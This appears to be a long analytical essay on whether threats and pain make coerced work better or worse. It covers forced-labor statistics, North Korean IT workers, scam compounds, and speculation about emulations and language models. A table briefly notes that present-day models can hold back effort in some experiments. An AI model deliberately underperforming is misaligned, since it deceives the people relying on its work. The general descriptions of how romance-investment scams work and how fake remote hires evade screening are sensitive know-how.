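| Construction | 16.3% | 7.2% | 2.3 |
| Manufacturing | 18.7% | 13.1% | 1.4 |
| Mining and quarrying | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.0 |
| Other services | 32.0% | 48.6% | 0.7 |
| Agriculture | 12.3% | 27.4% | 0.4 |

If the care-intensity thesis explained where forced labor occurs, we would expect construction, mining and farming near the top and domestic work near the bottom. Only construction ranks as expected. But many of the world's farmers work their own land and have no employer who could coerce them. Counting them in the workforce lowers the ratio for agriculture and raises it for domestic workers, nearly all of whom have an employer. Domestic workers make up about 4.5 percent of employees, and their ratio falls to 1.8 when only employees are counted.

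The sectors are also too broad to separate work that depends mainly on effort from work that depends on care. Construction includes both electricians and men who carry bricks, and services include both hotel cleaners and truck drivers.

Migration may explain more of the pattern than the type of work does. About 14 of every thousand adult migrant workers are in private forced labor, compared with 4 of every thousand other workers. In many of the construction cases, recruiters had charged migrants extortionate fees, and migrant domestic workers often have visas that tie them to one employer.

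### How employers coerce people

The surveys also asked what kind of coercion people had faced.

| Form of coercion | Share of adults in private forced labor |
|---|---|
| Withheld wages | 36.3% |
| Threat of dismissal, used against people with few alternatives | 20.8% |
| Direct threats | 19.3% |
| Financial penalty for leaving | 9.6% |
| Manipulated debt | 5.1% |
| Isolation | 4.5% |
| Physical violence | 3.7% |
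| Confiscated identity documents | 3.1% |
| Threat of deportation | 2.5% |
| Confinement | 2.2% |
| Deprivation of food, water or sleep | 1.9% |
| Threats against family | 1.3% |
| Sexual violence | 0.5% |

Withheld wages are almost ten times as common as physical violence. Together, direct threats, threats against family, both kinds of violence, confinement and deprivation affect at most 29 percent of the workers. Most forced labor today is therefore not a direct test of pain incentives.

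The figure for violence is probably too low. ILO, Walk Free and IOM write that most forced laborers face several forms of coercion at once, yet the shares reporting each form add up to only 111 percent. If everyone reported at least one form, no more than about 11 percent can have reported two or more. People may have mentioned only the main thing that kept them in the job. Someone answering for a brother abroad may also know that his employer never paid him but not that he was beaten. Fear can still matter where violence is rare, because in Dari-Mattiacci's model an effective threat is rarely carried out.

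The threat of dismissal is hard to classify. Fenoaltea thought the fear of losing a job could work much like the fear of a beating when dismissal meant hunger. Counting every threat of dismissal as a pain incentive would raise the maximum from 29 percent to about half.

Van der Linden distinguishes between why people take up work and why they do it well. The distinction matters here because most of these methods work by keeping people from leaving. Suppose an employer owes a bricklayer three months' wages at $300 a month. The bricklayer will lose $900 if he quits, and the sum grows every month. But he has no more reason to lay bricks carefully unless he thinks the employer will pay him for careful work. An employer who can keep the money by finding fault has a motive to find fault with everyone, and a worker who realizes this may not bother to be careful.

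About a fifth of workers in forced labor are in debt bondage, which means that they must work to repay an employer or recruiter, or that someone manipulates a debt to make them accept work they would otherwise refuse. The share is 43 percent in mining, 31 percent in agriculture and 27 percent in construction, but only 19 percent in domestic work and 14 percent in manufacturing. Debt bondage is most common in the sectors with the heaviest work, but this may be because lenders find more desperate borrowers there, so the figures don't show that debt makes people work harder.

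The surveys test whether employers can profit by taking away people's alternatives, as the models of Chwe and of Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume. About half of the workers said they were working against their will because their hours were longer than they had agreed to, and nearly half because they were paid very little or nothing. An employer can gain from long hours and low pay even if the work is no better.

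Researchers could test the care-intensity thesis more closely by comparing violence in construction with violence in domestic work, since the questionnaire asked about both the type of work and the form of coercion. If pain makes workers less careful, employers should use it less on nannies than on construction laborers.

### Prisons and other work for the state

State-imposed forced labor is mostly a legal category. More than half of the 3.9 million people in it are prisoners or detainees whose work breaks ILO rules. Under those rules, a government may make convicted prisoners work, but not people convicted of peaceful political offenses, and private firms may use prisoners only if the prisoners consent and work under conditions close to those of free workers. The ILO's supervisors have criticized Germany and the United Kingdom, among others, for assigning paid prisoners to private firms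 without their consent, but such cases provide little evidence about the use of pain to make people work.

North Korea's prisons provide much more direct evidence. The UN human rights office has reported "frequent beatings for minor infractions and failing to meet work quotas" among prisoners who build, farm, log and mine. Fenoaltea and Dari-Mattiacci would both predict threats in such jobs. But the prisoners also get starvation rations, so the state may care more about punishing them than about what they produce.

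The misuse of conscripts makes up another 27 percent of state-imposed labor. Egyptian law, for example, lets the government assign young people to factories and cooperatives if the army does not need them. The remaining 17 percent includes compulsory work for economic development. Turkmenistan has made public servants, private-sector workers and students harvest cotton under threat of substantial fines. This moved people from offices and classrooms to work whose results officials could weigh, much as planters weighed cotton in the American South.

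A recent American case involved lighter work. In November 2026, the private prison company GEO Group settled a forced labor lawsuit by former immigration detainees held in Aurora, Colorado, according to Freedom United's *Former ICE detainees win settlement in decade-old forced labor case right* (2026). The detainees said staff had threatened them with solitary confinement if they refused to clean shared areas. They also said they were paid as little as $1 a day for other jobs, such as kitchen and laundry work, under a program that the company called voluntary. A guard can easily see whether someone has mopped a floor, so the threat fits Dari-Mattiacci's model. But the case ended without a trial, and the dispute was about whether people worked at all, not how well.

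### Domestic and care work

About 1.4 million adults are in forced domestic work. Such work accounts for 17 percent of the women and 4 percent of the men in private forced labor outside the sex trade. Some employers of these domestic workers use pain incentives. A 25-year-old migrant told interviewers that her employer "forced me to clean or else she will kill me".

The ILO counts maids, cooks, gardeners, babysitters and tutors as domestic workers. An employer who is at home all day can easily check some of this work, as the owners of household slaves could. Parents who leave a baby with a nanny while they work cannot easily check the nanny's care unless they install a camera.

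Isolation and visa rules explain why coercion is common in private homes. A live-in worker may have no colleagues to confide in, labor inspectors rarely visit, and in many countries labor law does not cover her. If her visa depends on her employer, she can lose her legal status by leaving. These conditions make it less risky to mistreat her and harder for her to quit, but they don't explain how employers get careful work, since a nanny in this position could still be rough with the child.

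Changes in visa rules could help show whether captivity makes care worse. The United Arab Emirates has given migrant domestic workers the right to end their contracts, and Qatar now lets migrants change jobs without their employer's permission, although many domestic workers there do not yet benefit fully from the reforms. If families reported better care after their workers became free to leave, that would support Fenoaltea's argument. But the families might also have started paying more, so researchers would need to separate the effect of higher pay from the effect of being free to leave.

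Some households may accept worse work because it costs them so little. Suppose a family values good housekeeping at $600 a month and would have to pay $450 for it to a worker who is free to leave. A captive worker who gets $100 and does work worth only $400 leaves the family $300 better off, twice the gain from hiring the free worker. The argument is more convincing for dusting than for looking after a baby, because few parents would knowingly accept worse care for their child to save money. A son who hires a carer for a mother with dementia may never find out how she is treated, and she may be unable to tell him.

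Carers can also become attached to the people they look after. A nanny may hate her employers and still comfort their crying child at night because she is fond of him. The economist Nancy Folbre has called workers in this position "prisoners of love". In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the employer gets willing effort that he did nothing to earn and that his threats may not destroy. This may be the best explanation of how coercion and good care can coexist, though it would be hard to find out how often they do. It also limits what the example shows, since the care comes from affection rather than fear.

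Coercion in professional care can be mainly financial. Freedom United's *Scammed migrant worker pushes UK to change modern slavery policy* (2026) reports that, after a legal challenge by a Pakistani care worker, the British Home Office will recognize the financial exploitation of migrant workers as modern slavery. A recruiter can take a migrant's savings in return for a job without caring how well she will look after patients.

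### Why profits don't measure productivity

The ILO estimates that forced labor generated $236 billion in illegal profits in 2021. About three-quarters of this came from sexual exploitation, CTV News reports. Annual profit per victim was $27,252 in sexual exploitation, compared with $3,687 in other forced labor imposed by private actors, according to Nairametrics (2024).

| Sector | Annual profit | Adults in forced labor | Profit per adult |
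|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, including construction and mining | $35.0 billion | 6.2 million | $5,600 |
| Services, excluding domestic work | $20.8 billion | 5.5 million | $3,800 |
| Agriculture | $5.0 billion | 2.1 million | $2,400 |
| Domestic work | $2.6 billion | 1.4 million | $1,900 |

These results are probably somewhat too high, because the profits seem to include those from children and from adults whose sector is not in the table. Human Trafficking Search's *Profits and Poverty* explains that the ILO treats the profits as wages that employers have in effect stolen. Domestic workers earn little even when they are free, so there is less to steal from them. Domestic work's last place in the table therefore may not mean that coercion works badly where care matters. Profits also depend on location, since the same hour of work is worth more in a rich country than in a poor one.

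Like a convict, a forced worker can be less productive than a free one and still more profitable. If a free bricklayer produces $10,000 of value a year and is paid $8,000, his employer gains $2,000. If a forced bricklayer produces $7,000 and is paid $3,000, the employer gains $4,000, which is twice the profit from 30 percent less output.

The ILO's estimates would not reveal a fall in the quality of work done under coercion, because they draw on figures for the value that whole sectors produce, which comes overwhelmingly from free workers. Finding out whether coerced bricklayers do worse work, for example, would require inspecting the walls they build.

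## Coerced work at computers

A faulty program may crash the day someone buys it, while a bad wall built by a coerced bricklayer may go unnoticed for years. North Korea has put thousands of its citizens to work writing software for foreign companies that don't know who they have hired. In Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, criminal groups force trafficked people to defraud strangers of their savings online. Both jobs take attention and judgment, so if the care-intensity thesis is right, threats should be a poor way to get them done.

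### North Korea's IT workers

In 2017 the UN Security Council told UN member states to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019. Many did not, and North Korea still has programmers abroad, who get remote jobs using stolen or borrowed identities. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), published by a group of eleven governments, estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 of these programmers were abroad in early 2025, mostly in China, and that another 450 to 1,200 worked from inside North Korea.

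The same governments estimate that North Korea earned $350 million to $800 million from its IT workers in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with the average earnings of those abroad, about $10,000 a month, at which even 3,200 people would bring in only $384 million a year. Either the governments undercounted the workers (a UN panel thought in 2023 that there might be as many as 10,000 abroad), or a few very high earners bring in much of the money.

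A criminal case supports the average. The US Department of Justice alleges that two North Korean companies, Yanbian Silverstar and Volasys Silverstar, employed at least 130 "IT Warriors". The 14 people charged allegedly made $88 million in six years, according to the BBC's *North Korea sent me abroad to be a secret IT worker*. If the companies had 130 workers throughout, each brought in an average of about $9,400 a month, though some of the money came from extortion.

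A North Korean laborer in Russia brings in about $7,500 a year, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026). The average North Korean programmer abroad earns sixteen times as much, so the state has far more to lose by injuring him.

The state also invests in training. According to an interview carried by To Vima, Anton Koh, who later defected to South Korea, earned a place through exams at an elite middle school that fed a top university, and went to China soon after graduating. In Laos, experienced members of one team taught newcomers technical skills and English before leaving. Lack of training is therefore less of a problem here than in the evidence from the galleys and Potosí, which it makes hard to interpret.

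Each team has a manager who answers for its monthly income. The quota is usually at least $10,000 per worker, and the Silverstar indictment gives the same minimum, SecurityWeek reports. Koh's quota rose from $5,000 to $8,000 during the pandemic, when remote jobs became easier to find. Fortune (2025) reports that in 2025 North Korea doubled the quota for workers in China.

One manager in Russia set individual goals that ranged from $3,500 to $100,000 a month. He evidently had some idea of what each person could earn, so a programmer on his team had a reason to hide their own ability.

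Workers keep little of what they earn. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) estimates that the state takes 85 to 90 percent. Koh got 10 percent, or $800 in a month when he barely met the higher quota. Some workers have to use their own money to cover what they owe superiors and partners.

Overseas jobs are still in high demand because they can pay more than ten times what people earn at home. *Far from home* (Kim and Reddy, 2026) lists the chance to earn money among the attractions of IT work abroad. Koh also had steady electricity, good food and the internet in China, which he compared to seeing color television for the first time.

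### Coercion to stay and coercion to perform

Coercion to stay means punishing a worker for leaving, while coercion to perform means punishing him for working too little or badly. Only coercion to perform is a pain incentive for the work itself, so only it tests the care-intensity thesis.

North Korea clearly uses coercion to make workers stay. Officials reject applicants whose relatives have committed crimes or defected, and those they choose must leave their families behind, according to the BBC's *North Koreans working in China 'exploited like slaves'*. In Gerut's (2025) *North Korean operative reveals the inner workings of the IT scam*, the head of the South Korean human rights group PSCORE says the state may punish even a defector's distant relatives and has sent whole families to political prison camps for life. The Ministry of State Security helps deter defections from some of the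 teams. Workers like Koh also returned to Pyongyang every two or three years for about a month of political "re-education".

Workers also face threats over earnings. Kim Ji-min, the former programmer whom Gerut interviewed, worked at least ten hours a day and sometimes more than 18 when he missed his target. *North Korean IT workers forced into brutal workloads, surveilled 24/7* (Ji, 2025) describes a PSCORE study in which defectors said in interviews that workers who missed the quota got no pay, that team leaders humiliated them, and that some suffered physical abuse.

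The harshest account is an email from a man who said he was still an IT worker in China. He wrote that managers slapped workers who earned little in front of everyone and later beat them until they bled. A former diplomat vouched for his identity, but the BBC could not verify it.

His email also describes managers rewarding the best earners by taking them to a North Korean restaurant, where each could choose a waitress to spend the evening with, and the top earner chose first. The Silverstar companies allegedly held "socialism competitions" with bonuses and prizes. Koh had Sundays off if he met his quota, and he spent them shopping for American brands and eating grilled lamb with his colleagues.

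At a monthly meeting, Koh's manager handed each man his 10 percent in an envelope. The money was an ordinary reward, but Koh felt humiliated when his envelope was thinner than the others. It is hard to tell how much of his work the next month came from wanting the money and how much from dreading the next meeting.

Threats evidently motivate some of the coding, at least up to the quota. Above the quota, rewards probably matter more, as they did at William Weaver's ironworks.

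The man who emailed about the beatings said he received 15 to 20 percent of his earnings until the payments stopped in 2020, and he was still working in 2024. If he was telling the truth, current pay wasn't necessary to keep him working. But he may have expected the money later, as some North Korean factory workers did until they learned it was gone. We also don't know whether his work got worse after the payments stopped.

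Ideology may lead workers to put in some effort willingly, since the state presents handing over the money as a patriotic duty, but the security firm DTEX thinks survival is the stronger motive. Jin-su, a former worker who spoke to the BBC, compared the arrangement to robbery but said life abroad was still much better than in North Korea.

### Who checks the code?

North Korean managers watch their workers closely. Most workers have to record their screens, according to the FBI. Koh's manager tracked his browsing with monitoring software, though Koh found ways around it to read foreign news while others slept. A recording can show that a worker spent the night typing, but a manager would need time and expertise to judge the program the worker wrote.

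The deceived client tests the program instead, asks for changes, and stops paying if he isn't satisfied. His payments count toward the worker's monthly total, which the manager uses, without the client's knowledge, to decide whom to punish. The manager can therefore judge quality roughly without reading any code, much as Weaver could learn from the market whether his bar iron was good.

Clients seem to have been happy with many of these workers. Barnhart (2025) writes in *Six signs North Korea has agents in your company* that they "crushed deadlines" and were among the highest-performing remote workers. One team in Laos supplied developers to an American software company for eight years. A member of the team earned more than €200,000 in about a year from a European manufacturer. In 2021, another quickly lost a new job with an American financial technology company because he missed the project's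 milestones, but a similar company hired him the following year.

This is some of the best evidence against the claim that coerced people can't do careful intellectual work, but it overrepresents the successes. Barnhart works for DTEX investigating North Korean workers, and a company is more likely to remember a developer who stayed for years than one it dropped in a week without learning who he was. Some workers also hold several jobs at once, so a client may see good work from someone who is neglecting another client.

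A worker can meet a quota measured in money either by satisfying his client or by stealing from him. One team in China built gambling websites for $5,000 each, plus a monthly maintenance fee, then copied the users' data and sold it. Since late 2024, investigators have also seen more cases of workers who lost their jobs and threatened to publish their former employers' data. This is the multitask problem, except that the North Korean state gains from some of the work the client would consider bad.

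Income is also a poor guide to how hard someone worked in a given month. Another team in Laos earned between nearly $40,000 and more than $100,000 a month from March 2023 to June 2024. Payment platforms sometimes close accounts before the workers collect their wages. In October 2026 the United States seized 187 devices and charged 14 people with helping North Koreans get jobs (Reddy, 2026, *US announces sweeping crackdown on North Koreans working for American IT firms*). A programmer who relied on one of those machines could have lost his income no matter how good his code was.

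A manager who punishes every shortfall will therefore sometimes punish people for bad luck. In Dari-Mattiacci's model, this makes rewards the better choice unless punishment costs little. Many of the punishments in these accounts do cost little, since shaming a programmer costs nothing and making him work eight more hours may bring in money. The rewards also cost the state little, because a few hundred dollars means much more to someone from North Korea than to the state. The model can therefore explain why managers use both. Fenoaltea's argument also suggests that a frightened man at the end of an 18-hour day will write worse code, which is plausible, but none of these accounts includes measurements of it.

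### How much of the job is programming?

IT workers spend much of their day trying to get hired. Jin-su spent most of his time looking for identities to borrow. Koh messaged dozens of Americans a day, hoping some would rent him their identities. Asia Business Daily's *Using AI to Answer Interview Questions and Alter Faces* describes an operation that made 1,000 applications in a year and got nine offers. Sending applications takes persistence more than care, and a manager can easily count them, so threats should work well for this part of the job under either theory.

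AI tools have made it easier to get hired by helping applicants write résumés in fluent English, answer interview questions and alter their faces on camera. Teams also divide the work. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) describes a recruit with no technical skills whose job was to speak English in interviews and meetings while others wrote the code. Within days of arriving, she had a false identity and an interview with a client's chief executive.

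Some North Korean workers now hire freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria to do all of their coding for a fraction of the salary. The client may then be judging the work of a free person who doesn't know that a North Korean is involved. The same problem arises when an AI model writes the code, because the coerced worker may mostly be choosing what to ask for and checking the result. Good software from a North Korean account in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence about coerced programming than it was ten years ago.

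### Scam compounds in Southeast Asia

The second case involves harsher threats and a narrower job. In 2023 the UN human rights office cited estimates that criminal groups were forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to carry out online scams. Many of the captives had answered advertisements for well-paid office jobs. They were often well educated and spoke several languages, which made them useful for deceiving people abroad.

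In a common version of the fraud, a worker pretends to be an attractive stranger who has sent a message to the wrong number. He chats with the victim for days or weeks, then says an investment has made him rich. The victim puts in a small sum, sees false profits on a website the gang controls, and puts in more. Bosses supply scripts and photographs, but the worker still has to remember what he has said, notice when the victim is suspicious, and seem to care about her.

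Bosses set targets for contacts or money. Survivors told the UN human rights office and Amnesty International about beatings and electric shocks. Amnesty interviewed 58 people for a 2025 report on Cambodia. Bosses used violence to punish missed targets as well as escape attempts, so it coerced people to perform as well as to stay. They could also sell a worker to another compound or demand a ransom from his family. Those penalties can earn a boss money, so they cost him even less than a beating.

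Scam operations also reward workers. *Scam* (2025), by Ivan Franceschini, Ling Li and Mark Bo, describes a business that includes willing recruits as well as captives, and in which successful scammers can earn commissions. Some workers rise to lead teams. A captive who becomes a team leader may escape beatings by beating others, which makes it difficult to call his promotion an ordinary reward.

Persuasion takes skill, but a boss can tell whether it worked without understanding how. When a victim sends $5,000, the boss can see the payment and which worker's chats led to it, much as an overseer could judge a picker by weighing the cotton. The chats are also on the gang's phones and computers, so a boss who suspects that a worker is idling or warning victims can read them.

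Money is a less reliable sign of effort than of success. Suppose a worker contacts 200 people a week and each has a 1 in 200 chance of paying. Even if he works as hard as he can, he has a 37 percent chance of getting nothing that week. If the boss punished him whenever that happened, threats would cost the boss less than rewards only if a unit of punishment cost him less than about 1.7 times as much as a unit of reward. Over four weeks, the chance of getting nothing falls to about 2 percent, and the limit rises to about 54 times. A boss who waited longer for results could therefore use threats at much lower cost than one who demanded them every week. Counting messages gives faster feedback, but it encourages people to send many bad ones.

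The compounds show that violence can get people to do work that involves language, memory and some understanding of other minds, but not that captives do it well. A gang can contact thousands of people and needs only a few of them to pay, so it can profit from clumsy persuasion. A worker who hates what he is doing may also be careless in ways that save a victim, but nobody knows how often.

### Comparing the two cases

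| | North Korean IT workers | Captives in scam compounds |
|---|---|---|
| What bosses count | Monthly income | Contacts and money from victims |
| Who reacts to bad work | The client, who asks for changes or stops paying | The victim, who stops replying |
| Variety of tasks | Wide, from online shops to health apps and animation | Narrow, often with a script |
| Rewards | A small share of earnings, outings, life abroad | Commissions and promotion for some |
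| What prevents exit | Surveillance and threats to relatives | Guards, debts and ransom demands |

In both cases an outsider judges the quality of the work and the boss sees the result as a sum of money, which helps explain how threats can work in jobs that need judgment. The outsider has more information in the software case, because a client can test a program, whereas a victim who senses something wrong usually disappears. But the programmers also do more varied work, and their rewards seem more generous compared with what they had before.

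A Dari-Mattiacci supporter could argue that programmers get better treatment because their income is harder to interpret and they are expensive to replace. Fenoaltea could attribute the difference to the greater care that programming needs. The two groups also have different masters. One is a state that can reach its workers' families for decades, and the other is a gang that may have to move next month. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

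Much of what we know about the North Koreans comes from a handful of defectors. PSCORE introduced several of them to journalists, so their accounts are less independent than they look. Kim Ji-min told Gerut that his food was good and his quarters spacious. PSCORE's study quotes a Kim Ji-min, apparently the same man, who said that some of his co-workers had killed themselves. Both statements may be true, but either interview alone would be misleading.

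People who escape may have suffered more, or resented it more, than those who stayed. Survivors of the compounds also have reason to stress the force used against them, because police may otherwise treat them as criminals. Their accounts can still be true, and survivors from different countries describe similar abuse, but these problems make it hard to estimate how often people worked because of threats rather than commissions.

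Nobody has compared either group with free people doing the same job. The closest comparison is Jin-su, who still works in IT after defecting. He now earns less in total but keeps more. He no longer holds several jobs under false names, so his lower earnings don't show that freedom made him less productive.

Better evidence may already exist in the client ratings kept by freelance platforms and the corrections recorded in code repositories. Researchers could compare accounts later traced to North Korea with those of other freelancers who did similar work, and check whether errors increased as the monthly deadline approached. SC Media's *North Korea’s IT worker scheme funds Russia’s war effort, report finds* (2026) also reports a leak of data from a North Korean payment server, including chat logs and transactions. If researchers could match those records to the code, they might be able to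 see whether a programmer who missed his quota one month wrote better or worse software the next.

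## Whether pain could extract more work from a digital mind

A North Korean manager can threaten a programmer into working harder because the programmer feels pain and could probably do more. A digital mind may not feel pain, and it may already be working as hard as it can. A threat of pain will get more work out of a worker, human or digital, only if five conditions hold.

Pain could extract more work from a digital mind only if the mind is capable of more than it already does. Without this gap, called the effort margin, no incentive can raise output, however harsh. Effort must also burden the mind in some way, such as through fatigue or boredom, or it would have no reason to hold back. It must be able to hold back, which a pocket calculator can't do, and it must act to avoid suffering it expects. Finally, the owner must have no easier way to close the gap, because if he can get the same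 work by asking, he has no use for threats.

The answer depends on the kind of digital mind. An emulation is a copy of the structure of a particular human brain, and nobody has made one yet. Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its attempts and making whatever led to high scores more likely. Developers also use it on language models, so the middle column of the table is limited to systems that learned mainly from scores, such as game-playing programs.

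| Condition | Emulation | AI trained by reinforcement learning | Present-day language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can do more than it does | Yes, like the original person | Only if training left a gap | Yes, on some writing tasks |
| Effort costs it something | Yes | If its scores penalized effort | Unclear, but it avoids tedious tasks |
| Can hold back | Yes | If it has goals that shirking would serve | Yes, in some experiments |
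| Acts to avoid expected suffering | Yes | Only if it can foresee a penalty and avoids it | Threats have no reliable effect on its work |
| Nothing cheaper closes the gap | Doubtful, since owners can copy a rested worker | Doubtful, since owners can retrain it | Often false, since asking for more effort works |

### Slow computers and low scores

An operator decides how fast an emulation runs and how long a language model may reason before it answers. If the operator reduces either, output falls even though the digital mind is not withholding effort, so threatening it would achieve nothing.

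More computing can also make up for real shirking. Suppose an emulation costs $100 a day to run and works at 80 percent of its capacity. The owner can get the missing output by buying a quarter more computing for $25, so a threat that produced full effort would be worth at most $25 a day. If fear also spoiled a tenth of the work, the threat would raise output only from 80 percent to 90, a gain the owner could buy for $12.50. An overseer that needed as much computing as a worker would then have to watch more than eight workers to be worth its cost.

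A training score is not pain just because it is negative. Many training methods compare each attempt's score with the average and reinforce the attempts that did better. Under these methods, a program learns the same thing from 1 for success and 0 for failure as from 0 for success and −1 for failure. If the minus sign caused suffering, a programmer could end it by adding one to every score, without changing what the program learns.

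Training also works differently from a threat. A threatened slave works harder because he expects to be punished otherwise, but a low score changes the system itself, whether or not it expects anything. Some designers subtract points for using energy or writing long answers, and the system learns to economize, which looks like laziness. The designer can remove that penalty and train the system again, whereas a slaveholder could not make digging less tiring.

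A system with goals of its own might still shirk. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that AI workers with human-level abilities would have little reason to work well if their owners took everything they produced, and that they would be harder and more expensive to punish and watch than humans are. An owner could perhaps coerce such a system by threatening to frustrate its goals, but that would not be a pain incentive unless the system suffered.

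Experts disagree about whether any digital mind could suffer. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on living biology rather than computation, and the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) doubts that even emulations would be conscious. Many philosophers think that a good enough copy of a brain would feel what the brain felt. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, allow that some digital minds might be sentient. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding the moral status of digital minds* considers sentience in language models unlikely but not something we can dismiss. A threat could change the behavior of a system that feels nothing, so evidence that threats work would not show that a digital mind can suffer.

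### What an emulation would inherit

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a future economy where employers train one emulation of a human brain for a job and copy it a million times. Bryan Caplan predicted that most emulations would effectively be slaves. Hanson replied in *The Future of Slavery*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that slave owners have mostly used threats of pain for simple work such as rowing galleys, digging silver and picking cotton. In complex jobs, which depend on things like attentiveness and creativity, owners gave slaves more discretion and let them keep some income. He expected most emulations to do complex jobs, where using pain to control them would be inefficient.

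This is very close to Fenoaltea's distinction, though Hanson doesn't name him. Nobody seems to have applied Fenoaltea's argument about anxiety and ill will to digital minds, so extending it is an inference from evidence about humans. Hanson's historical examples are less clear than he suggests, since cotton picking took some care. He concedes that pain might suit some jobs. Copying would make those exceptions important, because one productive enslaved emulation could be copied enough times to staff a whole industry.

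Caplan argued that owners' main self-interested reason for not treating workers as slaves is that they don't know how much each worker can do. The owner of an emulation could find out by making a few dozen copies of it and giving them "life-or-death incentives to excel". He could then threaten every other copy with terrible pain if it did less. An emulation would have more trouble hiding its ability than a slave did, because the owner could restart the test as often as he liked.

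The test has a flaw if Fenoaltea is right. An accurate emulation would inherit the original person's susceptibility to stress, and in experiments on humans, stress impairs working memory. The terrified copies might therefore do careful work worse than calm ones would, and the owner would set the quota too low. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, also objected that the results would be useful only if later tasks were much like the tested ones. Designing a new engine, for example, is a different task each time.

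An owner might try to keep the threat of pain but remove the anxiety it causes. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests altering emulation software to mimic the effects of drugs or surgery, though he expects most such experiments to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill. People can avoid pain without being nervous, for example by booking a dental checkup while their teeth feel fine. But a drug that made an emulation calm about torture might also make it care less about avoiding it, and nobody knows how far the two effects can be separated.

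Emulations would make the question easy to test. An owner could set a thousand identical copies to work on the same program, threaten half, pay the other half, and count the errors. The owner could also vary the severity of the threat to find the level at which fear stops helping, as Yerkes and Dodson did with shocks to mice. Owners would then know which jobs pain suited, including any that require care.

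Owners of digital minds might rarely need pain to get more work from them. People are much more productive at some times than at others, and Shulman proposes saving an emulation at its most productive moment. Whenever a short task came up, the owner would start a copy from that moment, let it finish, and delete it. Shulman thinks this could multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. It would shrink the effort margin without threats, because every copy would start out fresh and interested.

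Many people would object to being deleted after an hour's work, so Shulman expects competition to favor emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared purpose. Owners could test copies in staged situations to find out which were loyal. A later Econlib post (2016) compares emulation to the "breakers" who made rebellious slaves docile for slaveholders, and says emulation would achieve the same result more quickly. Editing a mind so that it wants the work might be quicker still. Long points out in an interview, *Robert Long on how we're not ready for AI consciousness* (Rodriguez, 2026), that designers could make a digital mind's drives match what people want from it.

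In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered workers who would volunteer for slavery, and left open whether the most productive digital work would be enjoyable. The answer matters because competition would spread whatever state of mind got the most work done. A review of Hanson's book on the blog Bayesian Investor describes most of its emulations as fairly comfortable, but their comfort is part of his scenario and isn't evidence that real emulations would be comfortable.

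Competition could also make small gains from coercion decisive. Shulman expects emulations' wages to fall to roughly the cost of running them, so even a modest advantage would let one group outbid the others for computers. One reader of Hanson's post argued instead that such thin margins would make coercion unprofitable. If an emulation earned only 0.1 percent more than it cost to run, spending that 0.1 percent on monitoring it would use up the surplus. This is a good argument against enslaving emulations to take their wages, but a weaker one against hurting them to get more work, since a threat that raised output by even 5 percent would cover the cost of fifty times as much monitoring.

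### Copies, resets and grudges

A slave could remember a flogging for years and damage the vines in revenge, but an emulation's owner could erase the grudge by restoring a copy saved before the punishment. For short tasks, this would remove most of what Fenoaltea meant by ill will, although a worker can resent a threat as soon as he hears it.

On a long project, restoring an old copy of an emulation would also erase what it had learned about the work. An emulation that had spent six months designing a computer chip would lose knowledge it needed for the seventh, unless it had written everything down. Owners might edit out only the memory of the punishment, but they would need to know which parts of the brain held it. Ill will would therefore be hardest to remove on long projects, where it could do the most damage.

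Restoring a worker would also make punishment cheaper. A beating could reduce a slave's value, but an emulation's owner could restore the worker undamaged and lose only the computing time. If computing costs $100 a day, an hour of pain would cost the owner about $4.

An hour of pleasure would also cost about $4, so *k*, the relative cost of punishment, depends on how much the worker values an hour of pleasure compared with avoiding an hour of pain. Most people would probably give up many hours of pleasure to avoid one hour of severe pain. If the worker would give up ten, *k* is 0.1, and under Dari-Mattiacci's model threats would be the owner's better choice even for careful work, as they were for leased convicts. The owner would then have a reason to avoid threats only if they caused anxiety or resentment, or if another method were cheaper.

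Resets would also weaken some rewards. A Roman slave could save for ten years to buy his freedom, but a copy that will exist for an hour has nothing to save for. The owner could offer to benefit its other copies or the person it was copied from, if it cares about them.

The owner might not have to carry out his threats if he resets his workers, because they never learn that he didn't punish earlier copies. But an intelligent emulation could work this out and might ignore the threat, since the owner gains nothing by punishing it once the task is over.

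The reader who calculated the cost of watching suggested a way around this. An owner could raise one emulation in a harshly punishing environment, copy it, and only pretend that the punishments would continue. He would pay for the cruelty once and spread the cost over a million workers. But the memories that made the threat believable would also give every copy a reason to hate him. He would need someone who responded to cruelty with fear but not vengefulness, and he could look for one by testing many candidates.

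### Threats and rewards in prompts

Some people, including Google co-founder Sergey Brin, have said that language models tend to do better under threat. *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five models, all of them now old. The models answered 198 graduate-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, 25 times each, after a plain prompt and eight variations. The variations included threats to punch the model, kick a puppy or shut the model down, and offers of a $1,000 or trillion-dollar tip.

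The variations made little difference on average. With 40 comparisons on each set of questions, chance should produce about two statistically significant results at the usual threshold. Meincke and colleagues found 5 on the science questions and 10 on the engineering ones, but in some of these the scores fell. Two Gemini models did worse after an email threatening shutdown because they sometimes discussed the email instead of answering the question. The largest gain was almost ten percentage points, by one model on the engineering questions, after a story that combined a mother with cancer, a murdered predecessor and a billion-dollar payment.

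Accuracy on individual questions rose by as much as 36 percentage points. But if a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 tries will differ by at least that much about 1.5 percent of the time. With 198 questions, a few such differences should appear even if threats have no effect.

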